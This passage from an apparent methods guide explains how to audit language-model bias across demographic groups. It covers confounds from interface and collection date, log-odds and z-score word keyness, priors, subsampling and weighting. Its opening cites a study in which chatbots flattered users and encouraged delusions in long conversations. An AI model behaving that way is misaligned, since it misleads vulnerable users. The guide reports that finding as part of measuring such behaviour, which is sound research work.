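The effect of testing through an API instead of a chat app varies between models, so auditors can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies and delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API.

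The collection date also matters. An earlier benchmark tested GPT-5 through the same API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, helpful behaviour was far more common than harmful. A different team ran the August test, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in set-up probably doesn't explain the change. An auditor who collected group A's answers in August and group B's in October would have found a large difference between the groups even if the model treated them alike.

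### Words that seem distinctive of a group

Many audits list the words most distinctive of each group. If one model supplies a larger share of group A's answers than of other groups' answers, the words it uses more often than other models do will look typical of group A. These lists also depend on how much text each group has, even when the mix of models and prompts is the same.

The simplest score is an odds ratio, which compares how common a word is in one group's texts with how common it is in the other texts. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) applied it to descriptions and stories from three older models, with 50 texts per group. The top words included "dragon" for men and "coffee" for heterosexual characters. "Dragon" could reflect a stereotype about adventure, or it could rank high because of one or two stories about dragons.

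Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a more careful score, which they tried on speeches in the US Senate. For a word that occurs y times in a group's n words,

log-odds = log((y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α))

Here α is a pretend count, called a prior, that the auditor adds for the word, and α₀ is the sum of these counts over the whole vocabulary. The score δ is group A's log-odds minus group B's. Dividing δ by its standard deviation gives a z-score:

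z = δ / √(1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)), approximately

Suppose each group has 100,000 words and α is 0.5. If "dragon" occurs three times for group A and never for group B, δ is 1.9 and z is 1.3. If "support" occurs 600 times for A and 450 times for B, δ is only 0.3 but z is 4.6. Ranking by z puts "support" well above "dragon", whose three occurrences could easily be chance.

*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) used this method because its human and model texts were unequal in number. The method accounts for corpus size, but when corpora are unequal, many ordinary words can still seem exclusive to the larger one. Suppose a model uses a word once per 20,000 words for both groups, and group A has 100,000 words of text and group B has 10,000. The word will be missing from group B's text about 61% of the time and from group A's less than 1% of the time.

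Adding the same α to both groups can produce the opposite error. With an α of 1 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a word that occurs once for group A and never for group B is scored as 2.75 times as typical of group B, because the added count has more effect in the smaller corpus. The word's z-score is small, so the error matters mainly in lists ranked by δ.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), an audit of caste and religion in generated stories, instead sets α to the word's count in all the stories combined. This avoids favouring the smaller corpus, but most of the prior then comes from the larger group. Suppose a model uses a word 6 times per 1,000 words for group A and 3 times for group B. With 55,000 words per group, z is 4.3. With 100,000 words for A and 10,000 for B, z falls to 1.3, although the total amount of text and the model's behaviour are the same. Without the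 prior, z would be 7.3 with equal groups and 3.7 with unequal ones.

Some formulas don't adjust for corpus size. *InsideOut* (2025) compares interview scripts about one culture with scripts about all the others, and its printed formula uses the ratio of raw counts. With ten cultures and equal amounts of text for each, a word that the model uses twice as often for one culture might occur 200 times in that culture's scripts and 900 times in the others, for a z of about −19. A rare word used equally often for every culture might occur once in that culture's scripts and nine times in the others, for a z of about −2, so it would rank far above the first word.

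A similar mistake may explain a discrepancy in a worked example in *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of targeted messages. The word "driven" occurs 25 times out of 500 in one set and 10 times out of 600 in the other. The paper reports a smoothed odds ratio of 2.47, close to the ratio of the raw counts (2.5), but its formula gives 2.93.

The z-score also treats every word as an independent draw, although words cluster within texts, as *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) points out. In the earlier example, a single story that used "dragon" 20 times would give the word a z of 2.6, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Shuffling whole stories between the groups reveals the mistake, because that one story lands in group A in half of the shuffles.

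Subsampling removes the difference in size. The auditor draws whole answers at random from the larger corpus until the sample has as many words as the smaller corpus, computes the scores, and averages them over many samples. This gives rare words a similar chance of appearing in both groups and gives the prior equal weight in both. In the invented audit, where group B has three quarters as much text as group A, each sample would contain about 375 of group A's 500 answers. Each sample should include the same share of the answers from every prompt and model, or it can create a new imbalance.

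Subsampling groups to the same size discards data and leaves some bias. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, warn that standard measures of how differently two groups speak are severely biased in finite samples. With thousands of possible words and limited text, two groups will seem to differ even if they choose words in the same way. Using the same sample size for every pair of groups makes this bias more similar across comparisons, and shuffling the group labels shows how large it is.

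### Crossing, comparing within cells and weighting

In a crossed design, the auditor sends every prompt to every model through every interface at least once for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with names in their main rating test, where each of the 12 applications in a domain appeared under all 40 names. If a full cross is too expensive, an auditor can give each group the same quota for every combination of prompt and model. Templates keep the wording identical, and alternating between groups during collection ensures that an unannounced update affects both.

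Failures and exclusions can undo this balance, so the auditor should again tabulate the groups by prompt, model, interface and date before each analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend checking the composition of every subsample.

As with repeated responses, the auditor should then average the differences between groups within each prompt, but calculate them separately for each model. In the example with averages of 340 and 160 words, the difference is zero in both models, so the result is zero. A similar check works for word lists. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two sets of tasks, so only words distinctive in both rank highly. An auditor could apply the same rule to two models, which would keep out words that one model simply uses more than the other.

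If the corpus is already unbalanced, weighting can correct this. Group A has 400 answers from the wordy model and 100 from the other. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 make each model's answers count as 250, and the reverse weights do the same for group B. Both groups then average 250 words. But the 100 heavily weighted answers account for half the weight in each group's average, so if answers vary equally in both models, 500 weighted answers are only as informative as 320 unweighted ones.

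The choice of weights matters when the gap between groups differs across models. Suppose the wordy model writes 40 fewer words for group B than for group A, and the other model writes the same amount for both. Equal weights give a gap of 20 words. If 90% of users have the wordy model, weighting by users gives a gap of 36 words.

Those weights are the same for both groups, so they show whether the systems treat the groups differently when both use the same route. If people in group B mostly use a voice app and people in group A mostly type, group B does receive shorter answers, and weights based on each group's own habits would show that difference.

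Weighting can't replace answers that the auditor never collected. If group B has no answers from the wordy model, the auditor has to collect some or limit the comparison to the other model.
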